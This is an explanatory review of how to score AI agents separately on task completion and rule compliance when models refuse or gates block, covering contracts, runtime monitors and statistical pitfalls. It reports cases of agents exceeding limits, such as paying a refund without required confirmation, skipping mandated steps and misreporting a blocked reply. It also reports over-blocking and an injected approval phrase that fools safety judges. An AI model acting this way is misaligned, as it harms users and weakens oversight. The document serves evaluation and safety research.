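# Measuring rule compliance and task performance separately in AI systems that can refuse or block

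## Contracts, utility and the possible outcomes of a request

An AI agent is a language model that uses connected tools, such as a payment system or a customer database, to carry out a task over several steps. The people who deploy an agent give it a job and rules for doing it. Evaluators can separately score task performance, which is whether the agent did the job, and rule compliance, which is whether it followed the rules along the way. An agent can do well on one score and badly on the other. The scores are harder to interpret when the model can refuse a request or other software can block it, because a refused or blocked request is neither a completed task nor an obvious breach of the rules.

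In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk whose written procedure requires the agent to confirm that an order is eligible before issuing a refund. The payment tool pays out whether or not the agent has done this check. Mohammadi removed the eligibility check from 50 correct scripted runs and replayed them. In 25 of the 50, the customer still received the correct refund. A task checker that looks at the final amount passes those 25 runs, while a rule checker that examines the sequence of steps fails all 50. Because the agent is scripted, the result shows what each checker can detect, not how often real agents skip the step.

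Real agents take such shortcuts. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes an airline customer who asked for the refund on a changed flight to go to a certificate. The booking system rejected the certificate. The agent, running on Kimi-K2-Thinking, then sent $2,580 to the customer's gift card without asking again, although the airline's policy requires explicit confirmation before a financial action. The benchmark gave the agent full marks because its answer key also listed the gift card as the refund's destination.

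A contract is an explicit, checkable statement of what a system must, may and must not do on a task; many authors call it a policy. Utility is how much of the legitimate task gets done, usually measured as the share of tasks completed. Compliance is the share of runs in which the system breaks no rule of the contract, though some evaluators count only the runs where a rule applies. Joint success is the share of runs that complete the task and break no rule. The airline run counts toward utility but not toward compliance or joint success.

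### From software contracts to agent contracts

The idea of a contract comes from software engineering. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, compared a call from one piece of code to another with hiring a courier in Paris. The client hands over a package of at most five kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. Programmers can write such terms into code as conditions that a computer tests. A precondition is what the caller must guarantee before the call, and a postcondition is what the called routine must deliver in return. A class invariant is a property that every object of a given kind must have whenever other code can observe the object.

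A violated precondition indicates a bug in the caller, while a violated postcondition indicates one in the routine. A courier has no obligation to deliver an oversized parcel, so leaving it undelivered is not a failure of service. Likewise, whether an AI system's refusal is a failure depends on whether the request met the terms. Meyer also held that nobody may add conditions beyond the written ones. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, similarly forbids its judges to invent disclosure requirements that the policy lacks.

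This scheme fits agents less well than ordinary code. Their instructions are written in prose, their output varies from run to run, and some breaches hardly matter. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, examined a run in which an airline agent correctly canceled two duplicate bookings but broke a rule against subjective comments by telling the customer that the itinerary now made more sense. A checker that gave every rule equal weight would count that remark as heavily as an unauthorized payment.

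Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, deals with this by dividing rules into hard and soft ones. The framework keeps preconditions and invariants and adds rules on individual actions, such as spending limits and prohibited tools. A single breach of a hard rule, for instance a leak of personal data, fails the run. A soft rule, for instance one requiring a professional tone, tolerates a breach if the agent returns to compliance within a set number of steps, *k*. Bhardwaj defines satisfaction by two conditions:

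- With probability at least *p*, every hard rule holds at every step of the session.
- With probability at least *p*, whenever the share of soft rules that hold falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within *k* steps.

The recovery window makes a large difference to measured compliance. An agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99 completes 100 steps without a breach only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If a recovery mechanism repairs 95% of breaches in time, the chance that no breach goes unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 95%. Some of this gain comes from no longer counting repaired breaches, since the agent still commits an average of one breach per 100 steps. A compliance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rules the evaluator treated as soft.

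The calculation also assumes that failures at different steps are independent. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, later tested a related assumption, that two agents working in sequence fail independently, and found it badly wrong. Two copies of one model failed together on 90% of the missions where either failed. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) raises a different objection, that where recovery means relaxing a limit after a breach, an attacker can provoke breaches to loosen the limit.

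Requiring approval before a refund should be a hard rule, because nothing the agent does later can make up for missing approval. *EVA-Bench* treats confirmation the same way, so telling the caller afterwards does not satisfy a rule that required the caller's consent first.

A contract for an agent also has to cover cases where the task should not go ahead. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, a design method for company agents, replaces the single expected answer with a set of acceptable outcomes, and any member of the set satisfies the contract. The set can include declining to conclude. Song keeps three such endings apart:

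- An agent abstains when the evidence it needs is absent, out of date or inconsistent, and it admits this instead of guessing.
- It escalates when it hands the decision to a person who is answerable for it.
- It clarifies when the request itself is unclear and it asks the caller what was meant.

If a required lookup fails, the agent may only abstain or escalate, and it must name the missing item. An agent that reads a database timeout as "zero capacity" breaks the contract even if capacity turns out to be zero. Song also allows graders to return "indeterminate", which counts as a failure under safety and abstention rules but is excluded from the denominator under quality rules. The method relies on constructed examples, not a controlled experiment, but the distinctions already affect scores. In one case from *From Evidence to Action* (2026), Claude was asked to backdate a subscription refund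 when no proof of cancellation was available. It made every required lookup, attempted no refund and reported "block", but the answer key had "defer", so the run scored zero. No money moved, so the zero reflects the agent's stated decision, not an unsafe action.

Contracts contain duties as well as prohibitions, so an agent can violate one by doing nothing. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that changed login code, stopped once the functional tests passed and left a necessary security step undone. On the paper's coding tasks, such omissions accounted for most of the safety failures of both models tested. *Agent Contracts* (2026) uses the word "contract" in another sense, in which the terms include budgets for resources and time.

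### The outcomes of one request

A gate is any component outside the model that can stop, change or reroute the model's input, output or action. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) describe an example contract that requires approval before a refund and caps the refund at $42. If an agent has approval but proposes $50, the gate rejects the call before the payment is made. Depending on the contract, their gate can also redirect the agent to a safe alternative or escalate to a human.

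With a gate in place, a request can end in six ways. The tested system may answer it correctly or incorrectly, the model may refuse it, or a gate may block the request, the output or the action. Blocks have different causes. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, separates unsafe actions from actions that are merely unrelated to the user's task.

An outcome is transformed when a gate edits, redacts or rewrites something before it reaches the user. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a similar case. A customer asked for a $989.70 refund to a Mastercard, but the shop's policy allowed only the original payment method or a gift card on file. The gate returned a "revise" verdict with its reason, which redirected the refund to a permitted method. The system finished the task within the rules, although the model's first proposal would have broken them.

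In a fallback, a second, usually weaker model answers a request that a gate blocked the first from answering. Finally, the system may do nothing useful because it stalls, loops or lacks the means to carry out the request. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a request for a goodwill credit that no connected tool can issue, so an agent's failure to issue it is not evidence of restraint.

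What each outcome is worth as evidence depends on whether the contract permitted the request.

| Outcome | Permitted request | Forbidden request |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | Direct evidence of capability, good or bad. No evidence of safety until someone checks the steps against the rules. | A committed violation if the answer supplies what the contract forbids. A working answer also proves the capability. |
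| Refused | A false block by the model. Capability unknown. | Evidence that the model is safe, if it could have done the task. Capability unknown. |
| Blocked | A false block by the gate, unless the model proposed a forbidden step. Capability unknown or only partly visible. | Evidence that the system is safe. No credit to the model, which may have tried. |
| Transformed | Capability of model and gate together. Safety depends on the delivered version. | Safe if the edit removed everything forbidden. The model's draft may still be an attempted violation. |
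| Fallback | Capability of the second model. Safety depends on the second model's answer. | A violation if the second model supplies forbidden content. Little evidence about the first model's capability. |
| Nothing useful done | A task failure, often from inability. May also breach a duty. | No harm from the request, but no evidence of restraint. Weak evidence of inability. |

A false block is a block or refusal of something the contract permits. Stopping the $50 refund was not a false block, even if the customer was entitled to $42, because the contract forbade the $50 refund. An escalation that the contract lists as acceptable is not a false block either. An evaluator has to judge the request and the individual action separately, and then read what the agent reports afterwards. In another task from the Era by Eon benchmark, a gateway blocks the agent's reply to a customer. The block is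 harmless, but the agent makes a false statement if it reports that the reply was posted.

Three further measures differ in how they treat non-answers. Coverage is the share of requests that the tested system answers itself. The answered-only score is the success rate among those requests. The refusal-as-failure score is the success rate over all permitted requests, counting every non-answer as zero. Suppose a system receives 100 permitted requests, answers 60 and gets 54 right. Its coverage is 60%, its answered-only score is 90% and its refusal-as-failure score is 54%. If 9 of the 54 correct answers broke a rule, joint success is 45%. If those were the only breaches, compliance is 85% over the answered requests but 91% over all 100, because the 40 unanswered requests count as compliant.

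### Attempted and committed violations

A committed violation is a forbidden output or action that took effect, not an attempt that a gate stopped. *MobileGrail* (2026), which studies agents that operate phone apps, locates the violation at the action that first produces the forbidden effect. Tapping "Send" on an unauthorized transfer is still safe if the tap only opens a confirmation dialog. Once the money has moved, restoring the earlier state does not cancel the violation. Sharma and colleagues grade breaches of workflow rules similarly, by whether the illegal step succeeded, was attempted and then corrected by the agent, or was caught beforehand.

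Attempts matter because they are evidence about the model itself, whereas committed violations also depend on its gates. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports one condition in which Llama 3.1 had an attempt rate of 82% and an effect rate of 41%. Counting only effects would have missed half of the attempts, which could succeed if the same model ran behind a weaker gate.

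### Two errors in reading the scores

One error is to mistake lost capability for safety. A system that fails at most tasks will also fail at most forbidden ones, so its low violation count reflects incompetence. The opposite error is to mistake a safeguard's refusals for a lack of capability when the model behind the safeguard could have done the work.

Xiao and colleagues' results on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, show how success or safety scores can mislead when reported alone. They measured success as goal completion on permitted tasks and safety as correct blocking on forbidden ones. Without the procedure or any gate, the model gemini-2.5-flash scored 91% on success and 32% on safety. With a second language model judging each of its calls, it scored 24% and 98%. With their contract-based gate, it scored 90% and 98%. The 91% shows that the model can do customer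 service, but a reader who saw only the 24% might conclude otherwise. Most of the 98% safety came from the gate, so that score alone might lead a reader to credit the model with too much. The 32% is a poor measure of how well the model follows the procedure, because the unguarded model had not received it.

In the healthcare tasks, success fell from 90% to 83% under the contract-based gate. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent rather than the gate, because the agent received a message explaining the block and was allowed to retry but did not.

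## Formal results: why high utility does not imply compliance

### Bounds on joint success

Evaluators often publish utility and compliance as two separate percentages. These figures limit joint success but usually do not determine it. Let U be utility, S compliance over all runs and J joint success. Every run that counts toward J also counts toward U and S, so J cannot exceed the smaller of the two. The lower limit comes from counting failures. A share 1 − U of the runs miss the task, and a share 1 − S break a rule. Even if no run does both, the failures add up to (1 − U) + (1 − S), which leaves at least U + S − 1 as joint successes. A share cannot be negative, so:

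max(0, U + S − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(U, S)

A system with U = S = 80% over 100 runs misses the task in 20 runs and breaks a rule in 20. If these are the same 20 runs, the other 80 are joint successes. If the two sets don't overlap, only 60 are. Joint success can therefore be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Multiplying the two scores gives 64%, which is correct only if task failures and rule breaches occur independently.

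Refusals push joint success toward the lower limit, because they usually count as compliant but complete no task. Suppose all 20 uncompleted runs in the example were compliant refusals. Then all 20 breaches occurred in the 80 completed runs, and joint success is exactly 60%. An evaluator who also publishes the refusal rate can narrow the range, here to a single value.

Utility alone puts no limit on compliance. A system with U = 100% has J = S, and S can be anything from 0% to 100%. Huang (2026) likewise notes in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* that a bound on the probability of task failure does not bound the probability of a violation.

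If utility (U) is higher than compliance (S), the two scores are enough to show that at least U − S of all runs completed the task while breaking a rule. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents tasks with engineering constraints, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it. A completion rate of 43.6% and a full-compliance rate of 19.0% imply that the agent completed at least 24.6% of the tasks with some constraint unmet. These figures do not show that it completed any task with every constraint met, because U + S is below 100%, which makes the lower limit on J zero.

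The range widens as the number of requirements grows. If a run must meet ten requirements and each holds in 95% of runs, the share of runs that meet all ten can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Zhu and colleagues' strongest system, Claude Opus 4.8, met 70.1% of individual constraints but met every constraint on only 19.0% of tasks. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to memory. A model's average recall of single facts does not determine how often it recalls every fact that an action depends on.

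Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that both bounds are attainable, so tightening them requires more data. They show that for four components that each work 75% of the time, the lower bound on the rate at which all four work together is zero. Measuring how often components succeed together raises the lower bound. In one of their tests, it rose to 0.41, compared with 0.25 from data on pairs alone. An evaluator who has the record of each run can count joint successes directly and doesn't need the bounds.

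### Dilution

Compliance over all runs can look high because a rule seldom applies. Suppose a rule applies to 5 of 100 tasks and the agent breaks it every time. Overall compliance is 95%, but compliance on the tasks where the rule applies is 0%. If the violations do not stop the agent from finishing those 5 tasks, utility does not change.

In general, if a rule applies to a share *a* of the runs and the agent breaks it in a share *v* of those, overall compliance is 1 − *a* × *v*. The same overall score of 95% is consistent with very different behavior:

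| Share of runs where the rule applies | Overall compliance | Compliance where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 95% | 90% |
| 10% | 95% | 50% |
| 5% | 95% | 0% |

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in business software, measures compliance only on the 165 of its 555 tasks that contain a prohibition, so the other tasks don't inflate the score. The most compliant model, Nemotron Super 3 120B, scored 95.2% on those 165 tasks, with eight failures. Counting the other 390 tasks as compliant would have raised its score to 98.6%. The model ranked only 14th overall, so the most compliant model was not among the best at completing the work.

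Counting only the runs where a rule applies may leave few runs. An agent that keeps a rule in all five runs where it applies scores 100%, but its true violation rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. Huang's framework therefore reports both the number of runs in which each rule applied and the number in which the agent broke it.

### How utility survives violations

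Utility can stay high while an agent breaks a rule if the rule applies to few tasks, an effect called dilution. Breaking a rule that applies to 5% of tasks can lower utility by at most five percentage points, even if every violation causes the task to fail.

An agent can also break a rule and still score high utility when the task checker examines only the end state. Huang describes a telecom agent that reads that a phone line's contract has ended and restores the line anyway. The rules forbid this, but the benchmark scored the run as a success. Such a checker can require that an action happened, but not that another action never happened along the way. Huang proves more generally that if two runs look the same to a checker but only one complies, the checker must be wrong about one of them. A better judge of end states would not help, because the end state doesn't show which steps the agent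 took.

The run was one of 456 that Huang examined from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The benchmark's own checker failed 231 of them. A rule checker that read the full record flagged 160 of the 225 runs that the benchmark had passed, bringing the total to 391. Two further checks flagged another 16. Huang does not count the remaining 49 as compliant, since they may break requirements that none of the checks covered.

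Zhu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Adding constraints to coding tasks changed completion by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across 14 combinations of model and agent software, although completion rose for some combinations and fell for others. They caution that the small average change does not show that agents can satisfy all the constraints together, because an agent can solve a task while ignoring them.

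In other cases the forbidden step is a shortcut, and breaking the rule raises utility. Suppose an agent must verify a customer's identity before each of 100 permitted refunds, and the verification service is down for 10 of them. An agent that waits for the service completes 90 refunds and breaks no rule. An agent that skips verification in those 10 cases completes all 100 refunds but complies in only 90% of cases. Joint success is 90% for both agents, but ranking by utility puts the rule-breaker first. Training or selecting agents on utility alone would favor the shortcut.

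### Monitors that halt or edit a program

A gate can prevent some violations from taking effect. Much of the relevant theory predates language-model agents. It comes from runtime enforcement, the study of programs, called monitors, that check and correct another program while it runs.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analyzed monitors that can only halt the program. Before each step, the monitor compares the proposed step and the history so far with the policy, and it terminates the program if the step would break the policy. One example policy forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor for it needs two states:

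- It starts in a "no file read" state, in which it permits every step.
- When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a "file read" state.
- In the "file read" state it permits every step except sending. If the program tries to send, the monitor halts it.

Schneider calls such machines security automata and proves that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that nothing bad ever happens. The proof relies on two facts: the monitor has access only to the past and the next step, and the program might stop at any moment. The monitor therefore cannot allow a violation on the chance that a later step will repair it. It also has to detect every violation after a finite number of steps.

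"Nobody waits forever for the printer" fails this test because any wait so far might still end with access, while "Nobody waits more than ten minutes" passes because an eleven-minute wait is a definite breach. Monitors still cannot enforce some safety properties. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002), in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, repeat Schneider's warning that a monitor cannot stop time, so it can recognize that a deadline has passed but cannot prevent it.

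Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, developed the theory of monitors that can change what a program does as well as halt it. They compare four machines:

- A truncation automaton can only halt the program, as in Schneider's analysis.
- A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue.
- An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions of its own.
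- An edit automaton can halt, suppress and insert.

The main example is a market in which anyone who takes *n* apples must pay for *n* apples. When a program takes apples, the edit automaton holds the action back. If the matching payment comes next, the automaton releases both actions together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and cancels the transaction. A truncation automaton must either halt the program when it takes the apples, which could stop a customer who was about to pay, or let it continue, which could let a thief leave.

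An edit automaton can in principle enforce any rule that a computer can check on a single finite run, by holding actions back until the whole sequence is acceptable. This works only if delaying actions doesn't change their meaning, and many programs need the result of one action before they can choose the next. If the monitor must pass each acceptable action on immediately, and the program could attempt any sequence of actions, all four machines can enforce only safety properties. An AI agent that calls a tool and waits for its reply is usually in this position.

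### Soundness and transparency

Ligatti and colleagues judge a monitor by its soundness and transparency. A monitor is sound if everything it outputs obeys the policy. It is transparent if it preserves the meaning of every run that already obeys the policy. A transparent monitor can still edit such a run if the meaning stays the same. In the apple market, paying before taking is equivalent to taking before paying, so the monitor may swap the order.

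A gate that blocks everything is sound, because no forbidden action gets through, but it is not transparent, because it also blocks compliant runs. It would still get a perfect score if evaluators measured only compliance. A gate that passes everything is transparent, but it is unsound as soon as the agent proposes a violation. Since neither property implies the other, evaluators need to measure both how often a proposed violation takes effect and how often the gate blocks or changes something that the contract permits.

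Schneider noted the same problem with overly strict policies. A monitor that enforces a policy also enforces every weaker policy it implies, and the strictest policy permits nothing.

Blocking everything is sound only if a program that does nothing violates no policy, an assumption that Ligatti and colleagues state explicitly. The assumption fails for contracts that include duties, such as reporting a data leak, because a gate that blocks the report causes a violation.

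A transparent gate leaves an agent's compliant work alone, but it does not make an incompetent agent finish its tasks, so evaluators still have to measure the utility of the agent and gate together.

In practice, monitors fall between full transparency and none. Bauer and colleagues say that a monitor enforces a policy "conservatively" when its output always complies but it may edit runs that needed no editing. They propose ranking such monitors by which leaves more runs intact or, if two leave the same runs intact, by which makes fewer edits on average. The false-block rate of a gate on an AI agent similarly measures how transparent the gate is.

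Soundness can fail where a monitor's instructions have gaps. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for automatically turning safety rules written in a formal logic into correct suppression monitors. It also describes a hand-written monitor that suppresses certain requests to a server but has no instruction for a "close" message, so in the paper's model it permanently stops intervening once that message arrives. A test of a gate should therefore include actions its designers did not plan for.

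### Repairing a run that breaks the rules

Soundness requires a monitor to produce a compliant output for every run, and transparency protects runs that already comply, but neither specifies how the monitor should repair a bad run. Bielova and Massacci (2011) raised this objection in *Predictability of Enforcement* after a case study in electronic health care. They proposed another property, predictability, which they summarize as "no surprises on bad input". They model it on mathematical continuity, where a small change in a function's input produces only a small change in its output.

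*A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023) shows how permissive the two older properties, soundness and transparency, are. Suppose a policy requires a program to close every file it opens, and a program handles several files correctly but leaves the last one open. A sensible monitor would close the last file, but a monitor could also delete all the correct work on the earlier files or replace the run with an unrelated one that complies. All these repairs satisfy both properties, because neither protects a run that was not compliant.

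Reasonable repairs can conflict. Suppose a program must write a log entry between reading a secret file and sending a message. If it tries to send the message without logging, a monitor could halt the program, add the log entry or suppress the message. Taleb and colleagues' system generates the possible repairs, discards those that break the policy and picks the best of the rest using a ranking supplied by the user. The ranking has to come from outside the policy because all compliant runs are equally good under the policy.

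High compliance does not imply high utility either. A gate that replaces a forbidden refund with an empty message gets the same compliance score as one that redirects the refund to a permitted payment method, but only the second completes the task.

### What a gate on a tool-using agent can guarantee

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to gates that check an agent's tool calls. Many of these calls are irreversible, and the gate must decide before a call takes effect whether to allow it, block it or substitute another action. The paper's running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules. It must not email personal data to unapproved recipients, exceed a daily transfer cap for any recipient, or send anything after the user revokes access.

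Ray first assumes that the gate has perfectly accurate answers to every question needed to apply the policy. Under that assumption, a gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can keep track of which histories are still acceptable. In principle, such a gate only has to record the history and block any action that would make the history unacceptable. The transfer cap qualifies because the gate needs only a running total for each recipient and day.

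No other policy qualifies. If a policy is not a safety property, some endless run violates it even though every finite beginning of that run could still be extended into a compliant one. A transparent gate therefore has to allow every step, so it allows the whole violating run and is not sound. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate on irreversible payments has to allow or block each one immediately, and it cannot recall a payment if no confirmation comes.

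Allowing the gate to substitute actions does not extend the set of enforceable policies, although it can make false blocks less harmful. Huang gives another example of the limit, the rule "perform a diagnostic after every repair". No gate can enforce this rule by refusing calls, because refusing one action cannot make another happen. Compliance with duties to act therefore depends on the agent, and evaluators have to test it separately from the gate.

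### Gates that rely on a fallible judge

The rule about personal data does not meet Ray's assumption of perfect answers, because a model has to judge what counts as personal data. Such a judge typically gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate blocks actions that score above a threshold. The judge can err by missing a violation or blocking a compliant action. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks.

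For a single decision, Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical statistical result, to find the lowest false-block rate possible at each miss rate. No rule, combination of judges or extra layer of software that uses the same information can do better. This limit assumes that the gate does not influence which actions the agent proposes.

The bounds on joint success also apply when judges are combined. Suppose a gate blocks an action whenever either of two judges flags it. If each judge misses 10% of violations, the gate misses between 0% and 10%. If each judge wrongly flags 10% of compliant actions, the gate wrongly blocks between 10% and 20% of them. The exact figures depend on how often the judges err on the same actions.

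Ray also shows how to guarantee a limit on violations with a method called conformal calibration. To keep the share of unsafe episodes below δ when an episode has *H* steps, the evaluator holds the miss rate at each step to δ/*H*. The evaluator scores a sample of known violations and sets the threshold low enough that the judge misses at most δ/*H* of them. The guarantee holds on average, and only if violations in deployment resemble those in the sample.

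When the sample is small, the method may meet its guarantee only by blocking everything. With *n* known violations, it sets the threshold low enough to do this unless (n + 1) × δ/*H* is at least 1. A 5% limit therefore requires at least 19 known violations for a single step and at least 399 for 20 steps. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Only 35 were violations, and each calibration used half of them. At a 5% limit, all 23 gates blocked everything. At a 10% limit, the gate based on Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of compliant instructions. The test used instructions without the surrounding conversation, so error rates may differ for real tool calls.

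An attacker can also undermine the guarantee by changing what the judge reads. Ray edited the text of each violation to include a short phrase claiming an administrator's approval. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rates of 8 of the 11 judges in this test by 20 to 60 percentage points. Calibrating on ordinary violations does not protect against such attacks unless the evaluator has established how much an attacker can raise the miss rate and allowed for that increase.

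Blocking an action also changes what an agent does next. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate and whose judges have identical error rates. After a block, one system stops safely, while the other proposes another violation. Evaluators cannot tell the two apart by any analysis of ungated runs, so they have to run the agent with the gate in place. When Ray did this on 389 attack tasks, the stricter of two gates prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when the gate was present.

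Ray therefore asks evaluators to report a gate's miss rate and false-block rate at the threshold they use. The area under the curve, a common summary statistic, averages over all thresholds, so it does not show how the gate performs at any one of them. Ray also asks evaluators to state whether the agent can see that the gate has blocked it and to rerun the same tasks with and without the gate.

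## Statistical analysis: how counting non-answers changes a score

When an evaluator turns a gate on, some requests get no answer, and the evaluator has to decide how to count them. The common ways of counting give different scores for the same runs. Each score measures something useful, but readers can easily confuse them.

### Four scores from the same requests

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 requests. The contract permits 900 of them and forbids 100. With the gate off, the model attempts all 900 permitted requests and solves 720. It answers 60 of the forbidden requests and refuses the other 40.

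The evaluator then turns the gate on and sends the same requests again. The gate blocks 90 permitted requests, 45 of which the model could have solved, so the number solved falls to 675. It also blocks 90 of the 100 forbidden requests. The model answers 6 of the remaining 10 and refuses 4. Finally, the evaluator adds a fallback model, which solves 36 of the 90 blocked permitted requests.

| Question about the permitted requests | Score | Calculation | Result |
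|---|---|---|---|
| How many can the model solve without the gate? | Gate-off score | 720 / 900 | 80% |
| How many does the gated system solve? | Refusal-as-failure score | 675 / 900 | 75% |
| When the gated system answers, how often is it right? | Answered-only score | 675 / 810 | 83.3% |
| How many does the system solve with its fallback? | Fallback score | (675 + 36) / 900 | 79% |

The 80% is the relevant score for estimating what the model could do if an attacker got around the gate. A company deciding whether to buy the system needs the 75% or the 79%, depending on whether the product includes the fallback. A user deciding how far to trust an answer they have received needs the 83.3%.

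The refusal-as-failure score equals coverage times the answered-only score, here 90% × 83.3% = 75%. Any two of these figures determine the third, but the gate-off score cannot be calculated from them because the gated runs do not show how the model would have handled the 90 blocked requests.

The fallback score measures two models working together, on permitted requests only. If the system forwards every request the gate blocks, the fallback model also receives the 90 blocked forbidden requests. If it answered 9 of those, committed violations would rise from 6 to 15, but the fallback score would stay at 79%.

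Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, had to choose between these scores for a real model. Their benchmark has 203 life-science tasks in which agents check data, verify analyses and propose hypotheses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 108 of the 181 data and analysis tasks and only 2 of the 22 hypothesis tasks. It averaged 83.8 out of 100 on the analysis tasks it answered. That is higher than the 81.7 scored by Claude Opus 5, the best of the eight ranked models, but Opus 5 attempted the full set and Fable 5 answered 56.9% of it.

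Huang and colleagues therefore print coverage beside each of Fable 5's scores, leave the model out of the ranking and give it no overall score. They describe a score that counts refusals as zero as a different "estimand", the quantity a study sets out to estimate. They also calculated a fallback score by using Opus 5's recorded results wherever Fable 5 had none, but did not test this combination as a live system. It scored 74.9 overall, slightly below the 75.6 of Opus 5 alone. Some of the gaps were not observed refusals, because the test protocol had not run those tasks on Fable 5.

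### What a pooled score hides

Some evaluators combine permitted and forbidden requests in one score, crediting each solved permitted request and each forbidden request that gets no answer. In the worked example, the system earns 720 + 40 = 760 points with the gate off and 675 + 94 = 769 with it on, so the pooled score rises only from 76.0% to 76.9%.

The gate cut committed violations from 60 to 6, but users also lost 45 solved tasks. The pooled score offsets the 54 prevented violations against the 45 lost tasks, leaving a difference of only 9 requests in 1,000. A reader who sees only that score might conclude that the gate makes little difference.

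The result also depends on the mix of requests, so an evaluator could make the same gate look excellent or harmful by changing the test set. If half the requests were forbidden and every rate stayed the same, the pooled score would rise from 60.0% to 84.5%. If fewer than about 8.5% were forbidden, turning on the gate would lower the score.

Counting blocks instead of violations is also misleading. The gate blocked 90 of the 100 forbidden requests, but the model would have refused 36 of those 90 anyway.

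Counting every non-answer as free of problems causes a related error. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examines audits that look for social bias in the text of a model's answers. Auditors often discard refusals first because they contain little text to assess. The researchers collected two sets of 360 responses from three small open-weight models, using prompts that described American or North Korean people with various mental health conditions. The prompts for one set asked how the model would feel about a situation, such as renting a room to the person, and those for the other asked what action to take.

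All 154 confirmed refusals came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the first set, it refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 2.15. In the second, it refused 58 of 60 North Korean prompts and 33 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 1.76. An audit that discards refusals leaves out this difference in treatment.

Putting the refusals back did not solve the problem, because it made the gap between groups look smaller. Measured with Bias-Lexicon, a list of loaded terms, the average bias score of North Korean responses was 2.16 times that of American ones when the North Korean set contained only answers, and 1.95 times when it included refusals. A polite refusal contains few loaded terms, so it lowers the average, most of all for the group that the model refuses most. The ratios also fell when two language models judged the responses, from 2.38 to 2.03 and from 4.96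 to 3.78.

With one other word list, HurtLex, the ratio did move in the expected direction, from 0.79 to 1.18. Kashif and colleagues traced the rise to a single entry, "can", which matched the first part of "can't" in every refusal. Without that entry, the ratio was 0.77.

The original refusal filter searched for "can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed 20 refusals in the second set that used a curly one. This error alone would have lowered the refusal ratio from 1.76 to 1.15.

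The study covers only one model that refuses prompts, and North Korean prompts might trigger refusals because of sanctions rather than nationality bias. The study shows that the error can happen but not how common it is. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group alongside the bias in the answers the model did give.

### Why the answered-only score misleads

In the worked example, turning on the gate raises the answered-only score from 80% to 83.3%, although the model has not improved. The gate removes 90 requests on which the model succeeds only half the time, so the remaining requests are easier on average. With the gate off, the model's score on those same 810 requests is also 83.3%.

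The size of the distortion follows from a short formula. Let *c* be coverage, *A* the success rate on answered requests and *B* the rate the model would have achieved on the blocked ones. The gate-off score is *cA* + (1 − *c*)*B*, so:

answered-only score − gate-off score = (1 − *c*)(*A* − *B*)

Here the difference is 0.1 × (83.3 − 50) = 3.3 percentage points. The difference can also be negative. If the model could have solved all 90 blocked requests, the answered-only score would be 630 out of 810, or 77.8%. The two scores are equal only when the model does equally well on blocked and answered requests, or when the gate blocks nothing.

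An evaluator who compares only the answered requests is conditioning on a post-treatment variable. The gate is the treatment, and it affects which requests get answered, so the scores with and without the gate come from different sets of requests. The same problem affects comparisons between two models that refuse different requests.

Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, found that a model's rate of stereotyped answers fell after safety training when non-answers were counted in the total, but rose when they were excluded. Han trained the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B in stages and tested it on KoBBQ, a Korean benchmark of social bias. The result comes from 8,139 questions about people in which the context does not settle the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". After a stage of safety training, the model chose "unknown" much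 more often. Stereotyped answers fell from 17.2% to 6.7% of all questions, but rose from 86.2% to 93.0% of the questions the model did answer.

A reader who saw only the second pair of figures might think that safety training had made the model more prejudiced. Han compared the results question by question:

- Before safety training, the model gave 1,397 stereotyped answers. Of these, 827 changed to "unknown" and 517 stayed the same.
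- Only 11 questions went from "unknown" to a stereotyped answer.
- Answers that went against the stereotype fell from 223 to 40, a steeper drop than the one for stereotyped answers, which fell to 535.

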